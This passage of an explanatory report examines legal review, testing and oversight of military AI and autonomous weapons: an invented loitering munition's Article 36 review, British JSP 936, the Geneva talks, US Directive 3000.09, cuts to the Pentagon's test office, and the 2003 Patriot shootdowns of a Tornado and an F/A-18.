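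Boothby wants tests to match the kind, source and quantity of data that the system will receive in service, and the tasks it will perform. He also says testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system go wrong, from hacking to a misread task, and test for all of them. This standard is probably too demanding, and a reviewer should expect the list to be incomplete.

### A loitering munition under review

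Suppose a manufacturer offers a loitering munition that circles for up to 30 minutes over a rectangular area marked on a map. It compares its camera images with three types of armoured vehicle and dives on the first match without human approval. The munition and its figures are invented.

The reviewer first asks whether Article 36 applies. The munition is plainly a weapon, and it is new to this buyer even if another army has flown it for years. The recognition model determines what the warhead hits, so the review has to cover the software too.

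The reviewer next checks whether any rule specifically bans the weapon. Treaties prohibit blinding laser weapons, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but no treaty bans autonomous munitions as such. The reviewer then checks whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering. The AI makes no difference here because the answer depends on the warhead, an ordinary explosive charge that lawyers have approved many times.

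The AI does matter when the reviewer asks whether soldiers can direct the munition at a specific military objective. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. The chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle on a flight when it finds no real target is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

where *f* is the error rate, here 0.001, and *N* is the number of civilian vehicles that pass under the camera.

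| Where the munition flies | Civilian vehicles it sees | Chance that it attacks one |
|---|---|---|
| Desert track | 20 | 2% |
| Farmland | 200 | 18% |
| Road into a town | 1,000 | 63% |

No treaty sets an acceptable percentage. A reviewer could reasonably forbid the munition's use near the town and still conclude that it is not indiscriminate by nature, because soldiers can direct it well enough in the desert. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. If the model confuses a common local lorry with a troop carrier, the true error rate in that district could be many times higher. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to support an error rate below one in 1,000, and they would have to repeat the trials for each landscape.

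Even a perfect image classifier would solve only part of the distinction problem. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a farm lorry can become one by carrying shells, and an armoured ambulance remains protected although it may look just like a troop carrier. Images show what an object is much more clearly than how people are using it. This is a good reason to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends in a working paper.

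That leaves proportionality. The munition can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so the officer who launches it has to do so in advance for every place where it might strike. If the box measures four kilometres by five, she needs to know what stands beside any spot where a tank might park during the next half-hour. If the reviewer limits flights to one square kilometre and five minutes, she may be able to watch the whole area before launch. A draft from the UN's group of governmental experts in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists limits of this kind: the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

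The likely result is a conditional approval that allows the army to use this software version against three vehicle types, in open country with little traffic, for five minutes at a time. Those conditions become part of the operating envelope, and the approval does little good if units don't know or cannot follow them.

### Can an unexplainable process satisfy the rule of distinction?

Suppose the munition passes its trials, but no engineer can explain how its network turns a picture into a decision to dive. Boothby asks whether good test results are enough when the system may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results. They would not be enough for the campaign group Article 36, which wants a treaty to ban systems that people cannot sufficiently understand.

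Britain's Ministry of Defence is more permissive. In its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), it accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system. It holds that effectiveness and performance are what matter, and that thorough testing can reveal the overall level of risk. The protocol's wording gives this view some support, because the ban on indiscriminate weapons concerns where soldiers can direct them and what they do, and does not mention how they work inside. Weapons operated by people also depend on thinking that nobody can inspect.

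Boothby agrees that people make mistakes, perhaps more of them as the pace of war increases. But others can usually identify, understand and learn from a person's error, whereas with AI they may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all. This seems the better argument for requiring explanations. If the munition hits a bus and investigators trace the error to a roof rack that resembles a gun barrel, the reviewer can bar it from districts with such buses. If they find no cause, the reviewer doesn't know which of the approved conditions are still safe, and the army must either ground every munition or accept an unknown risk of a repeat.

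He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set thresholds based on a system's function and the likely consequences of failure. Most uses of force would require a high or very high score, and a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a perfect one. He also expects a state fighting for survival to pursue a useful weapon vigorously, even if some lawyers think existing law prohibits it. Thresholds would give testers a target, but only if someone finds a way to measure trustworthiness. Until then, the lack of an explanation for a system's behavior is a better reason for more testing and tighter conditions than for automatic rejection, except in places such as towns, where scenes are too varied to test.

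### Is decision-support software a weapon, means or method of warfare?

The manufacturer could also sell its recognition model as a tablet app that marks likely armoured vehicles, with an officer deciding what to shell. The munition clearly needs a review, but lawyers disagree about whether the app does, even though the model weights are identical.

Those who would exclude the app from review argue that it only supplies information, as a map or an intercepted radio message does. They say it can't injure anyone, and that the officer, who can consult other sources, makes the decision and answers for it. They also see no obvious limit if everything that influences an attack counts as a means of warfare, since lawyers would then have to review even weather forecasts. The Geneva draft would not cover the app either, because it describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and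 engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

Lawyers on the other side point out that Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. An app that proposes most of an army's targets may affect civilians far more than a new type of shell. If an officer has 15 seconds to review each proposal, the app's mistakes will affect people on the ground much as a shell's would.

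Boothby writes as though reviews cover both kinds of system. He argues that a commander who receives either kind from the state is entitled to assume that its use is lawful, within the limits set out in the weapon review or the instructions for use. This counts against the narrow view, because a commander could make that assumption about an app that nobody has reviewed.

A state can avoid much of this argument by examining such software however lawyers classify it. JSP 936 covers tools for planning, logistics and target recognition as well as weapons. It also recommends that teams identify an operator's other sources of information, to establish how much influence the AI has. This is more useful than arguing over the classification, because an app whose suggestions officers regularly check against other sources carries less legal risk than one they cannot check.

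### Which updates need a new review?

On a strict view, software becomes a new weapon each time it is retrained, so it needs a new review. Few legal offices could keep up with a team that retrains its models as often as Maven's did. Waiting for each review could also leave soldiers using an old version with known faults.

The usual compromise is to review only significant changes. The Geneva draft asks states to review modifications that significantly change a weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. A new battery would not normally need review, but adding a fourth vehicle type would. Retraining on more pictures of the same three types is harder to classify, because nobody knows how much it has changed the weapon's behaviour until they test it.

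Suppose the old model mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, whatever its type. Retraining cuts the rate for cars to 0.2 in 1,000 but raises it for buses to 10 in 1,000. If buses make up 5 per cent of the traffic, the overall rate falls from 1 to about 0.7 in 1,000, and the manufacturer can truthfully report an improvement. But if a car carries two people and a bus 30, the number of civilians in the vehicles the weapon attacks rises from 3.4 to 15.4 for every 1,000 vehicles it encounters. A lawyer who receives only the overall rate would probably approve an update that makes the weapon more than four times as dangerous to civilians.

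The reviewer and the testers need to agree in advance which results will trigger a new review, such as any rise in errors on buses, ambulances or people. Testers can run those checks on every version, and most versions won't need to go back to a lawyer. This arrangement fails if the munition keeps learning after launch, because no one can test its later versions before launch. The Geneva draft addresses part of that problem by calling on states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

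### Britain's rules for the whole lifecycle

The latest published edition of JSP 936 appears to be version 1.1, from November 2024, although the ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years. The directive applies from the first idea to disposal. It separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, and this table lists only compulsory duties. It leaves most job descriptions to each part of the ministry, so "project team" in the table can include buyers, engineers and suppliers.

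| Stage | Who acts | What they must do or show |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Project team | Seek legal advice, assess the ethical risks and identify the hazards that AI introduces |
| Requirements | Project team | Define the operating context, including the expected data, and set performance targets for it |
| Data and training | Project team | Keep training, test and verification data separate, record where the data came from, and supply information on the model that risk owners need |
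| Testing | Project team, with separate verifiers | Demonstrate performance throughout the operating context, including its edges, and safe behaviour outside it |
| Approval | Officials at a level that matches the risk | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Fielding | The receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer | Understand and accept the risk of using the system |
| Use | Operating organisation | Monitor performance and surroundings, and withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably |
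| Updating | Project team | Test old behaviour as well as new |

Teams must take legal advice at the start and at any relevant later stage. They must also analyse which tasks people do and which the AI does, partly to provide evidence for legal reviews. For the loitering munition, that analysis would show that the launching officer judges proportionality and the software picks the vehicle. The reviewer would also receive a defined operating context and results from tests at its limits. Many reviewers elsewhere may have only a brochure and a demonstration.

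But the directive does not mention Article 36 by name or specify which updates require a new legal review. Retesting is compulsory after retraining, but another legal review depends on someone judging the stage "relevant". In the bus example, the tests might well reveal the problem without anyone reporting it to a lawyer.

The approval levels have a similar weakness. Projects with a severe or critical ethical risk go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Projects with a major risk go to a defence-wide body such as the investment committee, and those with lesser risks stay within the part of the ministry that runs them. Officials base the rating on the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. The munition could be rated a modest risk because its instructions restrict its use to areas away from towns, and a less senior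 official would then approve it on the assumption that units will always follow those instructions.

The ministry calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. Each major part of the ministry must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence project teams, notes that the second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing risk, is not public. The published part describes in unusual detail what teams must give a reviewer, but it doesn't show how often they do so.

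### Predictability in the Geneva talks

Reviewers in different countries can reach different conclusions about the same munition, and some governments want a treaty to settle at least the worst cases. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Under these proposals, the invented munition could remain lawful over the desert, where its users can foresee what it will do, but a version that hunted soldiers on foot would be prohibited.

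States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new measure. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate argued in September 2026 that existing law fully applies, that these weapons have large advantages, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

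The experts' draft of December 2025 would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. That wording covers the predictability of effects without using the word. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that in January some participants complained that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. By August, a new draft mentioned predictability and explainability, and the ICRC, commenting on that draft, urged states to retain the existing provisions.

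The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The organisation campaigns for a treaty and is the only source for this list of deletions, but Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing.

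The deletions may matter less than they first appear. The group's chair said when presenting the report that its measures against risk apply at various stages of the lifecycle and rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A state that took this requirement seriously would still have to test its munition over farmland and towns. But the text seems to have lost a set of named properties that a buyer could require a manufacturer to demonstrate, and the explicit link to the design stage, when changes are cheapest.

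The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. On 21 November, the delegates agreed that the experts should spend two more years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

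Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states at the UN General Assembly had backed a call for negotiations a month earlier. Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider talks outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments took that route to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Supporters would not need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

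## Approval and oversight of military AI in the United States

The United States has not joined the protocol that contains Article 36, and it opposed the plan in Geneva for a binding treaty. The rules for its military AI therefore come mostly from Congress and the Pentagon. Congress passes statutes, which the Pentagon has no general power to waive. The Pentagon issues directives, which are standing rules for the whole department that its leaders can rewrite. Those leaders also sign memos, which range from firm orders to statements of intent.

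Suppose the maker of the hypothetical loitering munition, which dives on armoured vehicles without human approval, offers it to the US Army. The first rules the project team encounters are also the weakest.

### Principles, tenets and a toolkit

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means the relevant staff understand the technology and how its developers built it. "Reliable" means a system has well-defined uses and engineers test it for them throughout its life. "Governable" means people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

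In May 2021, the deputy secretary of defense issued a memo with six tenets for putting the principles into practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The tenets cover oversight, troops' trust in AI, the AI product lifecycle, checking requirements, cooperation with allies and other partners, and staff training. A plan issued in 2022 divided the work into 64 tasks.

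In 2023 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office added a toolkit with questions and worksheets for each stage of a project. The munition's team would begin by writing down the intended use, the people it could harm and who is responsible for each risk. It would then turn the principles into requirements that testers can measure, such as a maximum error rate for buses. It would also record the results and plan how to monitor the munition in service. Thinking of buses this early helps because the team can then collect pictures of them.

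But the toolkit is voluntary, and the tenets are only slightly firmer. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, describes the tenets as a memo rather than a department instruction in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ. She adds that the Pentagon has signalled that its staff should follow them.

Few people are available to help teams do so. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During that time, the Air Force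 was building its own oversight structure and struggled to get working practices from other parts of the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

### What ten projects can show

GAO also asked how far project teams follow the tenets. It surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and one official from each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which reports these answers:

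| Question about the project | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Has the team identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do its requirements align with the responsible-AI tenets? | 4 said that none did |
| Will its outputs be continuously monitored after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

The six who had identified risks may have given the better answer, because any system carries some risk in war and a team that has found none may not have looked. The three who did not know about monitoring are a clearer concern, because a unit that checks nothing after deployment could miss a fall in accuracy like Maven's in Ukraine. However, they did not say that there was no monitoring, and Czyz noted that some of the projects were at an early stage.

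The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and its officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO did not select its ten projects at random and cautions against generalising from them. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of 11 to 60 per cent, or roughly 40 to 230 of the 378 projects. If officials tended to offer their best-run projects, such answers could be more common among the rest. The counts also rely on officials' reports about their own work.

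Although the sample is small, four cases are enough to show that, four years after the memo, the tenets had not shaped the requirements of every project. The survey cannot show whether the situation has since improved or worsened, and it predates the new AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026.

Two of the written responses are more useful than the counts because they identify causes. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps could not get responsible-AI tools in its classified environment, where the most sensitive projects run. The Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. A military that signs a contract without rights to that information has already limited how well its engineers can understand the model.

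### Two senior reviews under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has more force. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It applies most strictly to autonomous weapons, which it defines much as the Geneva draft does. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

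The munition would need approval twice. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering would all have to agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition would replace the under secretary for research and engineering in that group. The first review is more valuable for predictability because the design is easier to change at that stage.

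The directive also requires testers to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and status. The directive also requires autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles, which gives those principles a force they lack elsewhere. But it sets no maximum failure rate, so the officials have to decide how many trials are enough.

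If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets differ substantially from the original's. Britain's JSP 936 is vaguer on this point. Under the US rule, someone must still decide what counts as substantial, and the makers of the retrained munition that made more errors on buses could easily present it as a minor update.

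Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. They include operator-supervised defensive weapons, which protect bases and vehicles from sudden attack, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Whether a munition needs the review may depend on what counts as selecting a group. If an officer draws a box on a map and sends the munition after the tanks inside it, the Army could argue that she has selected a group. A sceptic would reply that she has only described a type of target, since she may not know whether the box contains any tanks.

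Software that only recommends targets, like the Pentagon's Agent Network, does not need senior review because a person decides whether to strike. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive this review for urgent military need, although the weapon must still pass a legal review. The Pentagon does not normally publish the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

### An independent office for operational tests

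The armed services run most tests of their own weapons, and they usually want those weapons to pass. Congress therefore created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), traces the decision to years of embarrassing failures, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in combat and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office sets test policy, oversees tests of major programmes and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. A separate statute bars major programmes from entering full production before operational testing is complete.

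The munition might never come to the office's attention. Whether a programme counts as major depends mainly on its cost, and a cheap munition or piece of software can still do a great deal of harm. Some programmes also use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding that Congress did not explicitly include in the office's duties.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to eliminate functions that no statute required and to cut its staff. He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), released on 30 June.

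| | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 by January 2026 |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programmes for each authorised post | 2.1 | 3.8, with 45 posts |

The last row, calculated by simple division, probably overstates the change in workload. The office lost fewer people than posts, because only 82 civilians and 12 military staff were working there when the order came. The starting figure is also uncertain. GAO's breakdown by area of warfare accounts for 89 posts rather than 126, perhaps because it omits two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One of them handled policy and emerging technologies, and would probably have dealt with many questions about testing AI.

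The staff cuts did not cause the whole fall in the number of programmes on the list. Some programmes had finished testing or merged, the Pentagon had cancelled others, and the office had decided that it no longer needed to watch some of the rest. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for the previous four years, so a fall of 92 in one year is unlikely to be routine.

The loss of expertise may matter more than the totals. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. An official who knows little about jamming will struggle to tell whether a test of an AI-guided drone was realistic. A halt to a support contract also interrupted access to test data for about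 two months.

Lower-ranking staff also took over the work of the office's senior civilian deputies, on top of their own. The deputies had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), draws on GAO to argue that this standing had helped the services take the office seriously.

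Oversight is most limited for the faster, middle-tier programmes. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes, according to Military Times, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. Its staff worry that the services could choose the faster route partly to avoid legally required tests. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

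Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. The absence of a known case is only weak reassurance, because an office with fewer experts will also find fewer faults. The audit covered the office's work on all kinds of weapons, so GAO's figures do not show how many AI systems have gone without independent scrutiny.

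In July 2026 the office removed its public test reports from its website. Readers now need a Pentagon identity card to open them, even those that had been public for years. According to Military Times, a defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build a detailed profile of American weaknesses from the collection. The concern is reasonable, since many harmless details can become sensitive when combined. But foreign intelligence services have had years to download the old reports, and the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August to demand an explanation, arguing that publication puts pressure on the Pentagon to fix serious faults.

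### Which rules can the Pentagon set aside?

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, so whether the board can waive a check depends on whether a statute requires it.

| Check | Legal form | Who can change or set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of 2020 and tenets of 2021 | Memos | The Pentagon's leaders |
| Responsible-AI toolkit | Voluntary guidance | The project team |
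| Senior reviews and testing duties for autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leaders, with a waiver from the deputy secretary for urgent need |
| The test office, its public annual reports and operational tests of major programmes | Statute | Congress |

Decision-support software has the weakest safeguards. Unless Agent Network becomes a major programme or the test office adds it to its list, the checks on it are mainly ones the Pentagon imposed on itself and can lift.

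Congress required a test office by statute but did not fix its size, so Hegseth could remove most of its posts without abolishing it. He did this by memo, which shows that a memo can have great force when it is the secretary's order about staff and money.

The strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. According to GAO's summary, responsible AI now means using models free from suppliers' usage rules that might limit lawful military applications, and buyers should treat a model's "objectivity" as a primary criterion. Those aims concern what a supplier allows and how a model answers, so a model could satisfy both and still fail in operating conditions such as snow. The strategy called for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing, with new deadlines for development, including a 30-day target for deploying new commercial models.

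In June 2026 President Donald Trump went further with a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 8 June 2026). He also ordered a new directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 version probably still applies. Under the defence authorisation act for 2024, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but the notice need not be public.

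The replacement's definitions may matter as much as its list of approvals. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours an update over a complete rewrite because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. If the new text defined drawing a box on a map as selecting a group of targets, the munition would not need senior review, even if the review requirement remained.

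The new directive could soon apply to many more weapons. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone projects under one headquarters. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, planners must discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by 31 December and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists do not include a new weapons directive.

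### The cost of delay and the cost of a fault

Hegseth said in November 2025 that he intended to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed or imperfect purchases so that troops are less likely to fight without the equipment they need. In January he argued that in a race over military AI, the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". On this view, delay can lead directly to deaths, when a base has nothing to stop an incoming drone, or weaken deterrence, if a rival sees the gap and thinks an attack could succeed.

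A memo on counter-drone weapons puts this view into practice. Hegseth reissued it in corrected form in November 2026, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, according to the Pentagon's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. They should reuse test data and earlier approvals for comparable cases, and lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

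Much of this is sensible. Repeating an identical review adds nothing, and the memo's time-limited approvals resemble the expiring test evidence that Richard and colleagues propose for AI agents. But it is hard to decide which cases are comparable. A recognition model that can tell drones from birds at a desert base may do much worse on a coast full of gulls, even though the equipment and its purpose are the same. The memo also requires officials to give written reasons for a refusal, but the announcement mentions no such duty for an approval, so a busy official will find it easier to approve.

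The trade-off can be put as a rough calculation. Suppose a new system would save *b* lives a month and a test would delay it by *m* months. Let *p* be the chance that the system has a serious fault, *d* the chance that the test finds it, and *L* the number of deaths the fault would otherwise cause. Testing first saves lives on balance if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *b* × *m*

In an invented example, a system would save one life a month, a serious fault in it would kill 30 people, and a three-month test would find 80 per cent of such faults. Waiting for the test would mean three lives lost, so the test is worth the wait if the chance of a serious fault is above 12.5 per cent. If the unit can use the system safely in a limited role during the test, fewer lives are lost to the delay and the threshold falls.

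Hegseth's argument is therefore strongest for simple systems that meet an urgent need and rarely have serious faults, and weaker for a new kind of AI whose fault rate nobody knows. Past results from similar systems would help estimate that rate, but the Pentagon has removed public access to the test office's reports and reduced the staff who can produce new ones.

Critics also dispute that careful testing conflicts with fast adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, and that troops need to know a system's limits. The Pentagon itself argued in its 2022 plan that trust would speed adoption. Maven's early history supports this view, since operators in Somalia disconnected software they found useless. On 21 September 2026, Senators Jack Reed,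 Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote to officials that they worried acceleration had taken priority over effective governance.

Testing earlier could reduce the conflict. In a separate report on weapons testing, GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers in a programme's planning, testing in repeated rounds, using digital copies of a weapon and asking users for continual feedback. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. A tester who joins the munition's team in its first month can ask for pictures of buses while the data is still being collected, and so avoid a long delay at the end. But early testing requires experienced testers, and the test office has fewer of them than it did.

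In a letter of 19 October 2026, the planners of the new drone command proposed that the Pentagon choose which systems to buy in quantity based on "competitions, exercises and combat performance", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat exposes problems that no test range can reproduce. But a unit under fire seldom records every launch, miss and wrong target, so the results may omit the failures a buyer most needs to count. Soldiers and civilians would also suffer the consequences of any fault that a trial could have found first.

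## Entering service with Patriot batteries and drone boats

An approved system still has to join a unit and work with its radios, airspace and crews, and some of this work must be repeated each time the system moves to a new theatre. The US Army's Patriot air defence system had been in service for 19 years when its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Patriot used hand-written rules rather than machine learning, but its failures are still a useful guide to what can go wrong with AI weapons because British and American officials investigated them and published their main findings.

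### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar follows each object in the air and records its path as a track. Software compares the track with stored criteria and shows the crew a symbol for the type of object. One type is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and so threatens the battery.

The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted reply called Mode 4 and a simpler, unencrypted one called Mode 1.

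In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the mode suited Safeguard because its users would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

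### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. It does not publish the criteria, but as a hypothetical example, if the software classified anything fast, descending, pointed at the radar and not responding to IFF as a missile, a jet returning to base with a failed transponder could meet that rule.

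The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. They saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, queried the track and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor hit an aircraft, killing its pilot and navigator instantly.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some failures of that kind triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the flight and found it working, but investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any query during the mission. The Patriot battery had never loaded the Mode 1 codes. Loading them might not have saved this aircraft, since a power failure could have disabled both modes, but it would have protected any aircraft that had lost only Mode 4.

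The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The British board of inquiry thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly despite its lack of working IFF. Waiting might have been enough to prevent the shootdown, because the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

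US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the aircraft's route. The American explanation is true but incomplete, and anyone who acted on it alone would have repaired transponders without changing the criteria.

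### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby so the software could stay in automatic mode without firing.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile. A command centre marked the same track as a missile, and then a second battery reported one too. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to a Central Command summary cited in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

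Hawley writes that the tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system could fire an interceptor at the track without further human action. The official inquiry found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. White saw the launch and tried to evade, but had less than ten seconds.

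The accounts differ on what the radars detected. Central Command's summary says the crews mistook the jet for a missile but does not explain how. Hawley says electromagnetic interference created a radar track where there was no object, and that the interceptor's seeker searched for a missile, found none and locked onto the jet. His account explains more, and he led the Army laboratory's review of the shootdowns, but Central Command's public summary does not confirm it.

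Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if their errors have different causes. Suppose one battery makes 13 missile reports, of which nine are real and four are false. If a second battery errs independently and wrongly confirms one false report in 100, almost every confirmed report is real. If the second battery is misled by the same cause three times in four, three of the 12 confirmed reports are false. Interference could plausibly affect two radars in the same area, and the command centre was relying on their data.

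### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

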